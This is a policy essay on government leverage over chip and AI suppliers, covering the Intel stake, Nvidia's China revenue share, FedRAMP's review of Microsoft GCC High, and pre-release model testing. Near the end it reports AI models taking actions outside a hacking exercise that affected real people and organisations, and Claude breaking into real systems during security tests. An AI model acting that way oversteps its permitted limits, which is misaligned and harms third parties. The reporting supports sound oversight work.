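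The other is the pool of shares set aside for Secure Enclave. If Intel's eligibility for payments ends with shares still in the pool, the government gets half of them free and Intel cancels the rest. For each share in the pool, the government can therefore pay $20 for the whole share or nothing for half of it. On share value alone, paying nothing is better whenever the price is below $40, as it was when the parties signed. That makes it easier for the government to withhold money if Intel fails to meet the conditions. It also gives the government a financial reason to find fault with Intel's compliance when the price is low, though the government would then lose the secure chips it wanted.

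These terms mainly affect where Intel makes chips and who owns its factories. They would do little to make the chips themselves more secure.

### A share of Nvidia's and AMD's China sales

The administration has also sold access to the Chinese market. In April 2025 it barred Nvidia from shipping the H20, a chip designed to comply with earlier export rules, to China. It reversed the decision after Nvidia and its rival AMD agreed to pay the government 15% of their revenue from such sales. In December 2025 Trump allowed sales of the more powerful H200, this time for 25%. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told lawmakers a year later that Trump had first asked for 50% and that he had countered with 15%, according to *Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, CEO says* (Cameron, 2026).

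There were at least two legal obstacles. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 forbids fees for export licence applications, as Tom's Hardware's *Congressman accuses Nvidia, Trump of violating constitutional restrictions on GPU export fees* explains. Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, warned the company that it had no lawful way simply to hand over profits, according to Representative Gregory Meeks, a Democrat who heard Teter's closed-door testimony. Meeks's account appears in The New Republic's *Nvidia's Top Lawyer Confirms Trump Put Our National Security for Sale*.

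In January 2026 the administration turned the payment into an import tariff. Chips made in Taiwan for Chinese customers must first enter the United States, where they incur a 25% duty and are tested by an independent laboratory. Chips imported to build up American industry are exempt, so the tariff works much like a tax on exports, as HotHardware's *Trump Outlines 25% Tariff On Advanced AMD And NVIDIA AI Chips* points out. Meeks calls this a way around the Constitution. Responding to a shareholder lawsuit, Nvidia's lawyers said the company had merely confirmed that it would follow federal regulations, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *Why did Intel give the US government a 10% stake?*.

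As security conditions of the sales, Chinese buyers have to adopt compliance procedures that include screening their own customers, and the laboratory has to verify each product's performance and security, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia's H200* (2026). The laboratory can test a chip before it leaves but can't tell who uses it afterwards. By Meeks's account, Teter did not know of any checks by Nvidia on the H200s that had reached China. Proposed chip-tracking laws would address part of this problem.

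The arrangement had probably raised little money by late 2026. Between December 2025 and May 2026, the Commerce Department approved the export of 879,868 chips to China, out of 3.4 million requested, according to congressional records described in Mathur's *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China*. But in July a Commerce official told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had arrived, according to Quaggin's *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (2026). Nvidia has since stopped shipping H200s to China. China's reluctance to admit the chips may be part of the reason, since Techzine's *US introduces AI chip tariffs and skims revenue from Nvidia and AMD* describes reports of delays at Chinese customs.

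The records give the number of chips but not their dollar value, and it is unclear how much the earlier 15% deal raised. At an assumed price of $25,000 per chip, a 25% share of the approved sales would have come to about $5.5 billion.

### Regulating a company while sharing its earnings

A revenue share can change which licences a government wants to grant. Suppose officials put the security harm from a $1 billion chip order at $200 million and see no other benefit to the state. Without a revenue share, they should refuse the order. If the state takes 25% of the sale, it receives $250 million, so approving the order leaves it $50 million better off.

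The H200 decision fits this account, since the administration cleared a stronger chip than the one it had barred eight months earlier. But it approved only about a quarter of the chips requested, and selling the rest at the same assumed price would have brought in almost $16 billion more. Companies may have asked for more than they needed, and the administration may have had other reasons to allow sales, so the figures don't show how much the money mattered. Huang told lawmakers that Nvidia gave $25 million to Trump's White House ballroom project before the approval. Meeks has questioned the gift but not produced evidence that it was a condition of the licences.

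Owning shares creates a weaker financial incentive. If a new rule takes $1 billion off a company's value, a state with a 10% stake loses $100 million on paper. The US government already takes 21% of corporate profits in tax, so it had an interest in its chipmakers' success before it owned shares in any of them. But the tax applies to Intel's competitors too, while the shares give the government a reason to favour Intel. In CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*, Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a free-market think tank, compares this to a referee having a personal stake in the teams.

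The political incentive may be stronger. The government has defended the Intel deal by pointing to its profit, and an official who has boasted about a share price will not want to announce a rule that lowers it. The whole block of shares, including those Intel had not yet released, was worth $61.7 billion at its peak in June 2026 and $27.1 billion on 1 December.

The Intel deal does not formally give the government information or votes, which defenders of state ownership can cite as benefits that a regulator might struggle to get. Intel described the holding as passive, with no board seat and no "governance or information rights", according to OPB's *Intel agrees to give US government $8.9B stake in its company* (2025). The government must normally vote as the board recommends, with exceptions that protect the agreement itself and Intel's relationship with the government.

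Ownership seems to matter more informally. Before announcing a $15 billion share sale in August 2026, Tan called Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who approved of the idea, according to Semafor's *Lip-Bu Tan sought US blessing for Intel's stock sale* (2026). But the government can also have influence without owning shares. Nvidia's board reinstated Huang in November 2026 after a scandal that raised security concerns, and the company said advice from senior US officials had given the board confidence to do so.

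The government could negotiate for formal rights. Its "golden share" in U.S. Steel lets it veto some corporate decisions. A similar share in an AI supplier could let it inspect security records or block the transfer of model weights abroad. The government could get much of this through regulation, without a financial interest in the company, but a share agreement may be quicker where no law exists.

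A government stake in Nvidia would create a sharper conflict of interest than its stake in Intel, because the government decides how many advanced chips Nvidia can sell to China. Trump said on 23 November 2026 that he "would have loved" such a stake but feared a lawsuit. He personally holds tens of millions of dollars in Nvidia shares. The White House says independent institutions manage his investments.

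### Proposed stakes in model developers

In June 2026, *US government could take a stake in OpenAI* (Thubron, 2026) reported that American officials had held preliminary talks that year about taking shares in leading AI companies. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had first raised the idea with Trump in 2025. In July the Financial Times reported a proposal for OpenAI to give the government 5% of its shares, worth about $42.6 billion, and for Washington to hold the same percentage of other leading developers. *OpenAI proposes 5% stake for US government amid Washington pressure* (Avcioglu, 2026) names Anthropic, Google and Meta as possible participants. Anthropic had not discussed a stake with the administration, and any deal would probably need an act of Congress, according to Artvoice's *OpenAI Has Proposed Giving The US Government A 5% Stake*.

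The proposal had apparently not led to a deal by December 2026. CBS News's examples of the government's 41 holdings include chipmakers and mining companies but no model developer. A Wall Street Journal tally, republished in Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies*, adds quantum-computing firms but also lists no model developer.

Altman presented the plan as a way for the public to share in the gains from AI. It would also be a supplier's inducement to a government that was delaying or restricting new models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Equal stakes would remove the reason to favour one developer over another, but the government would still lose money from any safety rule that made the whole industry less profitable. If such a rule cut OpenAI's $852 billion valuation by a tenth, a 5% stake would lose about $4.3 billion. The reported terms cover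 sharing wealth but do not tie the shares to security or testing. If the government wanted such conditions, it would do best to demand them before accepting the shares, while OpenAI still wanted the government's agreement.

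## Setting security conditions as a buyer

A government that buys a cloud or AI service can make security a condition of the sale. Refusing a product becomes harder as more offices adopt it, so a government that starts using a service before it has finished checking it loses much of its leverage. US reviewers spent most of five years assessing GCC High, a version of Microsoft's office software for sensitive data, without getting the evidence they had asked for. They authorised it anyway, partly because agencies were already using it.

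### From standard to remedy

FedRAMP, the US authorisation programme for cloud services, also covers AI tools that run in the cloud. OMB set it up in 2011, and GSA runs it. Before then each agency vetted every product for itself, and agencies sometimes interpreted the same requirements differently. Under FedRAMP, one review is supposed to serve the whole government. A product like GCC High goes through six steps:

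1. The government sets a standard. FedRAMP takes many of its requirements from a catalogue of security controls that NIST, the US standards agency, publishes. The requirements are stricter for systems where a leak would do more damage.
2. The supplier hires an outside assessor that FedRAMP has accredited. The assessor tests the product and reports on whether it meets the standard.
3. An agency that wants the product reviews the evidence and decides whether to accept the risk. Its approval, called an authority to operate, covers only that agency.
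4. FedRAMP reviews the same evidence and grants a central authorisation, which other agencies can rely on.
5. The supplier reports regularly on weaknesses and incidents, and agencies are supposed to read the reports.
6. If the supplier falls short, FedRAMP can demand corrections or withdraw its authorisation. The agency can also use whatever remedies its contract contains.

Central authorisation is worth the most to a supplier because it opens the whole federal market. But an agency could start using a product once it had given its own approval, even while FedRAMP was still reviewing the product, and this rule shaped what happened with GCC High.

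### The GCC High review

The Justice Department brought GCC High into government. Some of its officials worried about who might see court and law-enforcement records in the cloud, and its rules required a waiver for non-US citizens to work on its IT systems. The department's specialists thought GCC High could meet those rules. In early 2020 Melinda Rogers, the deputy chief information officer, approved the product and soon deployed it across the department. FedRAMP's public marketplace then listed it as "in process", which ProPublica compares to free advertising.

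FedRAMP's own review began that April. Congress's auditors had recently found that agency reviews were sometimes poor and that FedRAMP had authorised many products despite missing details, so its staff were examining new applications more closely. They soon noticed that Microsoft had not supplied data-flow diagrams, which show how data moves between servers and where the system encrypts and decrypts it. Without them, a reviewer can't tell whether sensitive data ever travels unprotected.

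FedRAMP asked for diagrams of every service in GCC High. Microsoft said this was too challenging, so the reviewers suggested starting with one service, the email system Exchange Online. Months later Microsoft sent a paper about its encryption strategy that left out where encryption and decryption take place. FedRAMP then gave Microsoft a template showing the level of detail required, but former reviewers told ProPublica that the diagrams never reached that level and that the review never moved on from Exchange to other services.

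Microsoft says it provided "comprehensive documentation" and found other ways to share what the diagrams would have shown. John Bergin, who handled the talks for the company, called the requests a "rock fetching exercise" and said there was no standard for the drawings. FedRAMP's template is a partial answer to that complaint, and FedRAMP reviewers said Amazon and Google routinely supplied this kind of detail. Still, a supplier can more easily dispute a requirement that reviewers explain case by case than a published one. Two people who had worked on Microsoft's government cloud services gave another explanation, saying the company's engineers struggled to map products built on decades-old code. Microsoft accepts that its systems are complex but says they meet federal requirements.

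The review changed course in the summer of 2023, after Chinese hackers broke into GCC, a cheaper Microsoft government cloud that FedRAMP had authorised. The White House's chief information security officer called Brian Conrad, FedRAMP's interim director, who came away believing that FedRAMP had to hold every supplier to the same standard, that the White House would back it if it stood firm, and that FedRAMP would take the blame if hackers got into another authorised product.

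In October Conrad told Microsoft that the review was over and that the company would have to start again if it still wanted authorisation. By then FedRAMP staff had held 18 technical sessions and spent 480 hours on the product, or about twelve weeks of one person's working time over three and a half years. This suggests the programme was stretched thin.

Microsoft turned to its customer, the Justice Department. According to a department official, Bergin complained that the delay was holding back sales and pushed the department to "throw around our weight". At a December 2023 meeting with Conrad and Rogers, who was by then the department's chief information officer, Bergin said FedRAMP should essentially accept the findings of the department and the outside assessor. Two people who were there say Rogers supported this and criticised FedRAMP's work. Microsoft says Rogers believes FedRAMP "improperly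 dismissed" the department's extensive evaluations.

Pete Waterman, a new FedRAMP director, restarted the review in the summer of 2024 with a new team. The reviewers set aside the argument about diagrams and looked at other evidence. They finished reviewing only Exchange Online and Teams, but found fundamental problems with how Microsoft scanned for weaknesses and how quickly it fixed them. In their summary, they reported "a lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture". Microsoft says FedRAMP never gave it this feedback.

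FedRAMP authorised GCC High on 26 December 2024, subject to continued oversight. A cover report listed the deficiencies, warned of unknown risks and told agencies to review the evidence carefully themselves. Microsoft says it has since met the conditions. It has also kept adding products to its US government cloud, such as the data platform Fabric (Stan, 2026, *Microsoft Fabric reaches the US government cloud*).

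### When refusal stopped being believable

FedRAMP could threaten to withhold authorisation from GCC High, but the Justice Department already used the product when the review began, so a refusal would have been disruptive from the start. The potential disruption grew as other agencies adopted it, taking the department's approval as a sign that it was safe. Defence contractors adopted it too, and by 2024 some feared losing Pentagon contracts if FedRAMP refused. Pentagon officials called FedRAMP to ask about the delay.

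A refusal by FedRAMP was still credible in October 2023, because it had ended the review. It probably stopped being credible at the meeting that December, when Microsoft could see that the department with the most to lose from a refusal would argue against one. A year later the reviewers explained in writing that refusing authorisation "would impact multiple agencies that are already using GCC-H" and that a conditional authorisation was the "better value". ProPublica reports that FedRAMP also lacked the resources to keep going.

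Nothing shows that Microsoft dragged out the review on purpose, and Bergin's complaint suggests that the delay was costing the company sales. But Microsoft could keep selling to agencies during the review, so it lost much less from the delay than it would have if nobody could use the product until the review ended.

The rule that allowed this had a reasonable purpose. FedRAMP's final reviews often took more than a year, and Justice thought the cloud was an improvement on its old government-run data centres, so making the department wait until 2024 could have left its records less secure. The rule does little harm when a review takes a month, but far more when it takes years, because agencies adopt the product in the meantime and their use of it becomes a reason to approve it.

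The government could have taken a middle course in October 2023 by letting existing users keep GCC High and barring new ones until Microsoft supplied the evidence. Microsoft would have lost future sales, and an eventual refusal would not have become more disruptive as new users joined. FedRAMP probably could not have done this without an order from OMB, because each agency decides for itself what to use.

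### Who pays the assessor

The supplier chooses and pays the firm that assesses it. An assessor that writes a harsh report may lose the client, and a supplier can look for a firm that asks fewer questions. FedRAMP knew about this problem and encouraged assessors to tell it privately what they would not put in their official reports.

A former FedRAMP reviewer says that two assessors of GCC High, Coalfire and Kratos, used this back channel in 2020 and admitted that it was "difficult to impossible" to get the information they needed from Microsoft. Both still recommended the product. Kratos denies that it would ever approve a product it couldn't fully vet and says Microsoft submitted all the required diagrams. Coalfire did not answer ProPublica's questions. Microsoft says it knows of no back channel.

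The private warnings gave FedRAMP information it might not otherwise have had, but they also weakened its position, because it could hardly quote a confidential remark against a favourable official report. Bergin used the difference between the warnings and the report to argue that FedRAMP accredits the assessors, so any complaint about their work was between FedRAMP and them. FedRAMP put Kratos on a corrective action plan, which can end in the loss of accreditation. Kratos disagreed with the decision but gave some of its staff more training.

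GSA says the system creates no inherent conflict of interest for professional auditors who meet its expectations, and that assessors should report problems formally. A government could reduce the conflict by choosing the assessor itself and billing the supplier.

Microsoft later hired some of the officials involved. Rogers joined in 2025. Lisa Monaco, who as deputy attorney general had launched a campaign against contractors that misrepresent their cybersecurity, became the company's president of global affairs. Bergin was a former Army official. Microsoft says there was "absolutely no connection" between Rogers's hiring and the GCC High decisions, and that Monaco does not work on federal contracts.

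No public evidence contradicts this, and Rogers had other reasons to want the authorisation. She had won praise for modernising the department's systems, and without FedRAMP's approval she would have taken the blame for a serious hack. But officials who might later want a job with a supplier have a reason to avoid conflict with it, even without an offer. A waiting period before officials can join suppliers would reduce that incentive, though it might deter technical experts from government work.

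### FedRAMP since the 2025 cuts

FedRAMP's budget fell from $22 million to $11 million during the 2025 financial year, with $10 million planned for 2026, according to Nextgov/FCW's *GSA launches second phase of FedRAMP 20x backed by OMB* (2025). The programme had lost about 50 people, leaving 28 employees. ProPublica attributes the cuts to the Trump administration's Department of Government Efficiency. In its own account of the year, FedRAMP (2025) also points to the end of pandemic-relief money that had topped up its budget.

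The smaller office approved far more products. It completed 131 authorisations by the traditional route that year, compared with a little over 350 in its first 13 years, and shortened the final review to under 30 days. It did this partly by putting nearly all its staff on the backlog and partly by changing the purpose of the final review. The review would now make sure that agencies had enough information to judge the risks, and FedRAMP would no longer try to remove every risk itself. This change was under way by December 2024, the month of the GCC High authorisation, so the later cuts to the office explain neither the change nor that authorisation.

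GSA now says FedRAMP's role is "not to determine if a cloud service is secure enough". A White House memo from July 2024 had called for an expert programme that could test suppliers' security claims. Former employees told ProPublica that FedRAMP has become little more than a rubber stamp, while GSA says it has stronger oversight than before. FedRAMP says the old process pushed suppliers into building separate government versions that were more expensive and worse than their commercial products. The number of approvals doesn't show whether FedRAMP has become more efficient or more lenient, because either change would increase it.

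If FedRAMP only passes on information, security depends on what agencies do with it. *Selected Agencies Need to Better Protect Cloud Data* (2026), a report by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), covers two cloud systems at each of four agencies. The agencies fully monitored only three of the eight systems. The Department of Veterans Affairs, for example, could not show that it collected and reviewed audit logs for either of its systems. The sample is too small to represent the whole government, but it suggests that many of the reports suppliers send in may go unread.

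New rules issued in June 2026 are meant to improve the evidence. They open a route called 20x to all suppliers, in which automated data about a system's security replaces much of the paperwork. The rules will bind every supplier from 1 January 2027, and FedRAMP will stop accepting new applications by the old route in June 2027, according to FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026). They also rename authorisation "certification" and replace the three levels of sensitivity with four classes, A to D.

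A supplier must now send a quarterly report listing incidents, planned changes and the weaknesses it has decided to accept. It has 15 minutes to make a first report of a serious incident in the most sensitive systems, down from an hour. Other changes reduce what suppliers must report. They used to report any incident that might have exposed data, but now report only actual or likely effects, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine explains in *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026).

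Suppliers also gain more freedom to change their products. They used to give 30 days' notice of any significant change. Now they must give advance notice only of changes that bring substantial new risks, and the notice period is 30 business days. They can report less risky changes up to 10 business days afterwards, and they need not report routine ones. The supplier decides which category a change falls into. This matters for AI because developers replace their models often, and a new model can behave differently from the one an agency approved.

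FedRAMP's *Updating to 2026 Rules* warns that suppliers that don't adapt will lose their certification. That threat should work on a company with few federal customers, but for a product used across the government, it would have the same problem as the threat to refuse GCC High. A smaller sanction introduced in July 2026 may be more believable. FedRAMP's marketplace now shows when a certified product is "In Remediation" or under a corrective action plan, which can put off new customers without cutting off existing ones.

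### Public criticism as a lever

Publishing a damning report about a supplier doesn't interrupt the government's supply either. The clearest test was the Cyber Safety Review Board's report on the 2023 hack of Microsoft's email service, *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The hackers had used a stolen Microsoft signing key from 2016 to forge login credentials and get into mailboxes at 22 organisations, including the commerce secretary's. The board, a panel of officials and private experts, called the intrusion preventable and Microsoft's security culture "inadequate".

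The investigation led Microsoft to correct a public statement. In September 2023, the company had announced that it had probably found how the hackers got the key. It had told the board by November that this account was inaccurate, but it did not correct it publicly until March 2024, when the board was finishing its work and had repeatedly asked when a correction would come.

After the report, Nadella cited the board's findings in a memo to Microsoft's staff, *Prioritizing security above all else*. The company also tied part of its senior leaders' pay to security milestones, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft is tying executive pay to security performance*, but a spokesperson would not give CFO Dive any details. Greene (2025), who helped create the board and later served on it, credits it in *What's Next for the Cyber Safety Review Board?* with moving one of the world's most valuable companies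 to "dramatic, public action".

It is hard to separate the report's effect from that of the hack, because Microsoft had announced its main security programme, the Secure Future Initiative (SFI), in November 2023, four months before the board reported. The programme's results are also hard to judge from outside. Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026) says that three objectives have reached their target, three are close and twelve have made significant progress, but Microsoft sets the objectives and assesses its own progress. *Anthropic's New AI Model Can Identify More Software Bugs Than Ever* (Dudley, 2026) reports that in April 2026 an Anthropic model found 90 critical bugs in Microsoft's SharePoint software, though this may reflect the new tool's abilities more than Microsoft's recent work.

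Criticism reduces a supplier's sales only if customers act on it, and the federal government largely didn't. Within about two months of the report, the Pentagon was planning to buy Microsoft upgrades, a plan that senators from both parties protested, according to Axios' *Senators express "serious concern" with Pentagon's Microsoft plan* (2024). The board had also urged FedRAMP to re-examine widely used services and hold special reviews in serious cases. By the end of the year, FedRAMP had authorised Microsoft's GCC High.

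The Trump administration removed all the board's members in January 2025, while they were investigating Chinese attacks on American telephone companies, according to The Record's *Trump administration dismisses members of all DHS advisory panels, including CSRB*. The administration had not replaced them by September. The board could not compel anyone to cooperate, and Greene recommends giving it a limited power to do so, since another company might be less forthcoming than Microsoft was.

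In July 2025 ProPublica revealed that Microsoft used engineers in China to help maintain the Defense Department's cloud systems. American staff with security clearances, known as "digital escorts", supervised them. The department's rules barred foreigners from its most sensitive data. Microsoft's security plan for the department described the escorts but did not mention that the engineers could be in China, according to Beecher Local's *Experts call for probe after Microsoft left out China ties* (2025).

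Microsoft defended the arrangement as tightly monitored, but after the story it stopped using these engineers for Pentagon work and later for other government systems. They had also worked on GCC High, despite the Justice Department's US citizenship rule. A Justice employee said officials there learned of this from the press. Microsoft concedes that its written plan for the department did not mention foreign engineers but says it told Justice officials about them before 2020.

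The two cases may differ because of what each critic asked for. The objection to the engineers was easy to understand, and Microsoft could meet it by reassigning work. But a poor security culture takes years to change, and outsiders can't easily tell whether it has changed.

### Remedies in the contract

An agency's contract can give it stronger tools than criticism, but these tools differ in how fast they work and how much they disrupt the agency.

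| Remedy | Cost to the supplier | Speed | Effect on the state's supply | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withholding payment | Part of the contract price | Weeks or months | None if the supplier has to keep working | Needs a measurable standard in the contract |
| False Claims Act suit | Up to three times the government's loss, plus penalties | Often years | None directly | The government must show that the supplier knew, or recklessly ignored, that its claims were false |
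| Termination | All future income from the contract | As fast as the agency can manage without the product | Cuts it off | The agency may have no replacement |

Withholding payment is the most useful remedy for everyday enforcement. It requires a contract that sets a target, explains how to measure it and states what happens if the supplier misses it. GAO found no such enforcement terms for three of the eight systems it examined. GAO had reported in 2024 that 17 of the 24 largest agencies did not require suppliers to have a plan for fixing violations. Withholding payment is also no use when the supplier charges nothing or only $1.

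The False Claims Act lets the government sue a company that knowingly makes false statements to get paid. The Act is useful for enforcing security promises because a supplier's staff may know that a claim is false long before the customer does, and it rewards people who bring a case on the government's behalf. Monaco's 2021 campaign relied on the Act. Prosecutors can also bring criminal charges. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced the indictment of a former employee of the consultancy Accenture, who allegedly misled agencies about a cloud platform's security and told others to hide its flaws from assessors. She has pleaded not guilty. Accenture says it reported the matter itself and faces no charges.

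No similar case over GCC High is publicly known, and the authorisation may have made one harder to win. The Supreme Court said in 2016 that if the government pays in full despite knowing that a supplier has broken a requirement, that is strong evidence that the requirement wasn't important to the payment. FedRAMP's cover report told agencies about the product's deficiencies, so Microsoft could argue that they knew about them when they bought it. It couldn't make that argument about anything it had concealed. The Justice Department would also be in the awkward position of bringing a case over a product that it had approved and defended.

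The government's remedies also depend on the type of contract. Most federal purchases follow the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), which supplies standard clauses and a procedure for disputes. Under these contracts, the government can order changes or end the contract whenever it chooses. During a dispute, the supplier normally has to keep working and claim money later, so an agency can withhold payment with less risk that the supplier will switch the product off.

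The Pentagon buys some AI through "other transaction" agreements, which that rulebook doesn't cover. In July 2025, for instance, Anthropic received a two-year prototype agreement of this kind worth up to $200 million. These agreements are attractive because the parties can write the terms to suit a new technology, but the law that governs ordinary contract disputes doesn't apply. Rights to terminate, withhold money or keep the service running during a dispute exist only if the parties negotiated them, as Tillipman (2026) explains in *Military AI Policy by Contract*. An agency that signs quickly may not notice that these rights are missing until a dispute arises.

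Tillipman focuses mainly on suppliers that want to enforce their own limits on military use, which the Pentagon's "any lawful use" terms are meant to remove. A buyer with a security complaint has much the same difficulty, because a dispute takes months or years and usually ends in a payment. By then, the prohibited use or data theft has already happened. The administration is also cutting back the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), so more will depend on what each agency can negotiate.

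Technical controls can act sooner. A supplier can build its limits into the software, and an agency can insist on logs that show who has opened its files. The State Department discovered the 2023 email hack, which Microsoft had not noticed, because it had paid extra for such logs and had written its own rule to search them for odd behaviour. Even so, the hackers had access to some mailboxes for at least six weeks and took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

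## Reviewing models before release

When a government tests a new model before release, its agencies don't yet depend on it, so a delay doesn't interrupt their work, but the developer loses sales every week it waits. In this respect the government is in a stronger position than it was with GCC High, which agencies were using throughout the review. But it has to get the model, and most of the evidence about it, from the developer. The EU's AI Act gives regulators a legal right to demand access, while American and British testers rely on the developer's consent.

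### What the testers receive

The main American body that tests AI models is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, the standards agency. It made its first agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024, when it was called the AI Safety Institute. In May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It has also renegotiated the OpenAI and Anthropic agreements to fit the Trump administration's policies, according to NewsGhana's *US Government to Test Google, Microsoft and xAI Models Before Launch*.

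CAISI can test a model before and after release. Developers often supply a version with reduced safeguards or none, as Edwards (2026) explains in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*. Testing without safeguards, such as filters that block requests for help with an attack, shows what the model could do for someone who got past them. Some tests take place in classified settings, and specialists from other agencies can take part. By May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Its agreements with developers don't let it veto a release, but it can warn the developer and the rest of the government if it finds something alarming.

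Britain's AI Security Institute also tests models by agreement. In 2026 it gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in which the model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The model ran without its usual cyber safeguards, and the institute left internet access on, as was then its standard practice. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

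The institute published a report on 4 August, more than two months before Anthropic published its own analysis. The institute had run the model itself, so it had its own record of the incident and did not have to wait for the company to disclose it. But its tests also caused the incident. A tester that removes a model's safeguards has to contain the model at least as carefully as the developer would, and the institute has since stopped leaving internet access on by default.

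CAISI used to publish its assessments too. In June the administration told it to stop publishing them while officials carried out President Trump's new executive order on AI, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. CAISI kept testing models for the government. Some officials thought Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, wanted more control over evaluations. The White House said the whole administration was working closely together. OpenAI, whose models CAISI tests, urged officials to preserve CAISI's power.

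In April the White House asked CAISI's new director, a former Anthropic researcher, to resign days into the job. Some officials attributed this to the administration's feud with Anthropic. If the director can lose the job over a dispute with one developer, other developers may doubt that CAISI's assessments are purely technical.

### Executive Order 14409

Under the June order, the National Security Agency (NSA) judges models only by their hacking abilities, so a model that was poor at hacking but could help someone make a biological weapon would fall outside the scheme. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), lets officials share the classified results with developers. It does not mention CAISI, and it gives NIST only a consulting role.

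The 30 days of government access are a maximum, so a company that offered five days would still meet the order's terms. The order also includes protections for developers' confidential information and intellectual property, which may limit what officials can publish afterwards.

A high score on the NSA's benchmark brings a model into the scheme, but the order sets no safety standard for the model to then pass or fail, and it gives no official the job of approving it. Some officials had earlier compared the plan to an "FDA for AI", after the agency that licenses medicines, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. But the final text states that it authorises no mandatory licensing or permits.

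The order left the working rules to a framework due within 60 days. The White House said on 3 August that it had finished the framework, but did not release the document, the testing metrics or a start date, as Wang (2026) reports in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*. The next day, officials went through a draft with OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and several smaller companies. The Yeshiva World's *AI OVERSIGHT* quotes a White House official as saying the tests would check whether a model can find software flaws, break into outside networks or otherwise help with a cyberattack. The White House did not disclose what counts as failure or whether a company that declined to take part would face consequences.

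The framework was still unpublished in mid-October. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) asks, among other things, which models the framework covers and whether it prevents developers from sharing them with foreign governments. The second question matters a great deal to Britain's institute, which tests some of the same companies' models.

The government has good reason to keep its test questions secret, since a developer that knew them could train its model to get a particular score. But the government could publish its thresholds, deadlines and penalties without revealing any questions. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, called the secrecy "baffling" (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*).

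### The limited release of GPT-5.6

The government began influencing releases before the framework existed. In the spring the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to give more customers access to its Mythos model, according to Claims Journal (2026). On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force two Anthropic models off the market.

Two weeks later OpenAI was ready to release GPT-5.6 to everyone, but at the government's request it first released the model to a small group of trusted partners on 26 June and told officials who they were. Altman called this "bad news" and said OpenAI was working with the government towards a general release as fast as it could. The administration reportedly approved a broad launch on 8 July, and OpenAI released the model the next day.

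The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the administration now has the main powers of a licensing authority, because it can set the standards, influence who gets early access and decide when the public may use a model. It argues that every developer faces an implicit threat after what happened to Anthropic. It also warns that an administration could secretly favour its allies, and gives the hypothetical example of one political party getting early access to a model before an election.

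The think tank accepts that a government may sometimes need to stop a model, and that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. It mainly objects that Congress never authorised the system. It wants a law that lets the executive restrict a model temporarily, with public disclosure and a right to go to court.

Developers have their own reasons to cooperate, since a security agency may know about threats they can't see. Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, said CAISI's technical and national-security expertise complements Microsoft's testing. Google also let the government see its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release.

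Limited releases were partly Anthropic's own idea. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, wrote that the company had Mythos-class models in February but didn't make them generally available until June. Until then, it offered them only to selected partners, mainly to strengthen cyber defences, and probably gave up a good part of its lead over competitors. Amodei also says he publicly supported giving the government power to block releases. His account appears in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

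But a company can see benefits in testing and still be afraid to refuse. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported in May that the labs saw a need to work with the government to avoid "more draconian steps". Suppose, with invented figures, that a two-week delay would cost a developer $100 million and an order to take its model off the market would cost $2 billion. The developer should accept the delay if it thinks refusing carries more than a 5% chance of such an order, or an even lower chance if it also expects to gain from the testing.

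OpenAI's consent doesn't show how free it was to refuse. It had to decide two weeks after the government had taken a competitor's models off the market, so refusing must have seemed to carry some risk. The scheme is voluntary in law, but a developer in that position had good reason to treat a request as an order. A refusal would be a better test of whether the scheme amounts to licensing. If a company released a covered model without waiting and suffered no penalty, it would be much harder to call the system licensing.

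### The developer holds most of the evidence

Testers who run a model for a few weeks can learn how it responds to their tasks, but not much about how it behaved during months of training and use inside the company. The developer keeps the records of that period and employs most of the people who can interpret them.

The records can be too large even for the developer to search reliably. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude had broken into real systems during security tests. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts to find them, but the search missed some transcripts. Staff came across these in August while assembling material for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and found a fourth incident among them.

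Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and used Claude to review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. It found nothing else as serious, according to its paper *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

Reading each of those 9.2 million transcripts for one minute would take one person about 77 years of full-time work. Outside reviewers will therefore need AI to search such records, and a government that uses the developer's own model for this has to trust the product it is checking. Still, the outside review helped before METR had read anything, because Anthropic found evidence it had previously missed when preparing for the review.

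The four incidents happened during tests, not while customers were using the models. A review held only just before release would probably come too late to prevent that kind of harm, so a government would need to know much earlier what developers are doing with their models.

Testing teams are small for this work. METR's main investigation of Anthropic in autumn 2026 addressed one main question and used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). CAISI has agreements with five developers, and AI experts call it underfunded compared with similar bodies abroad.

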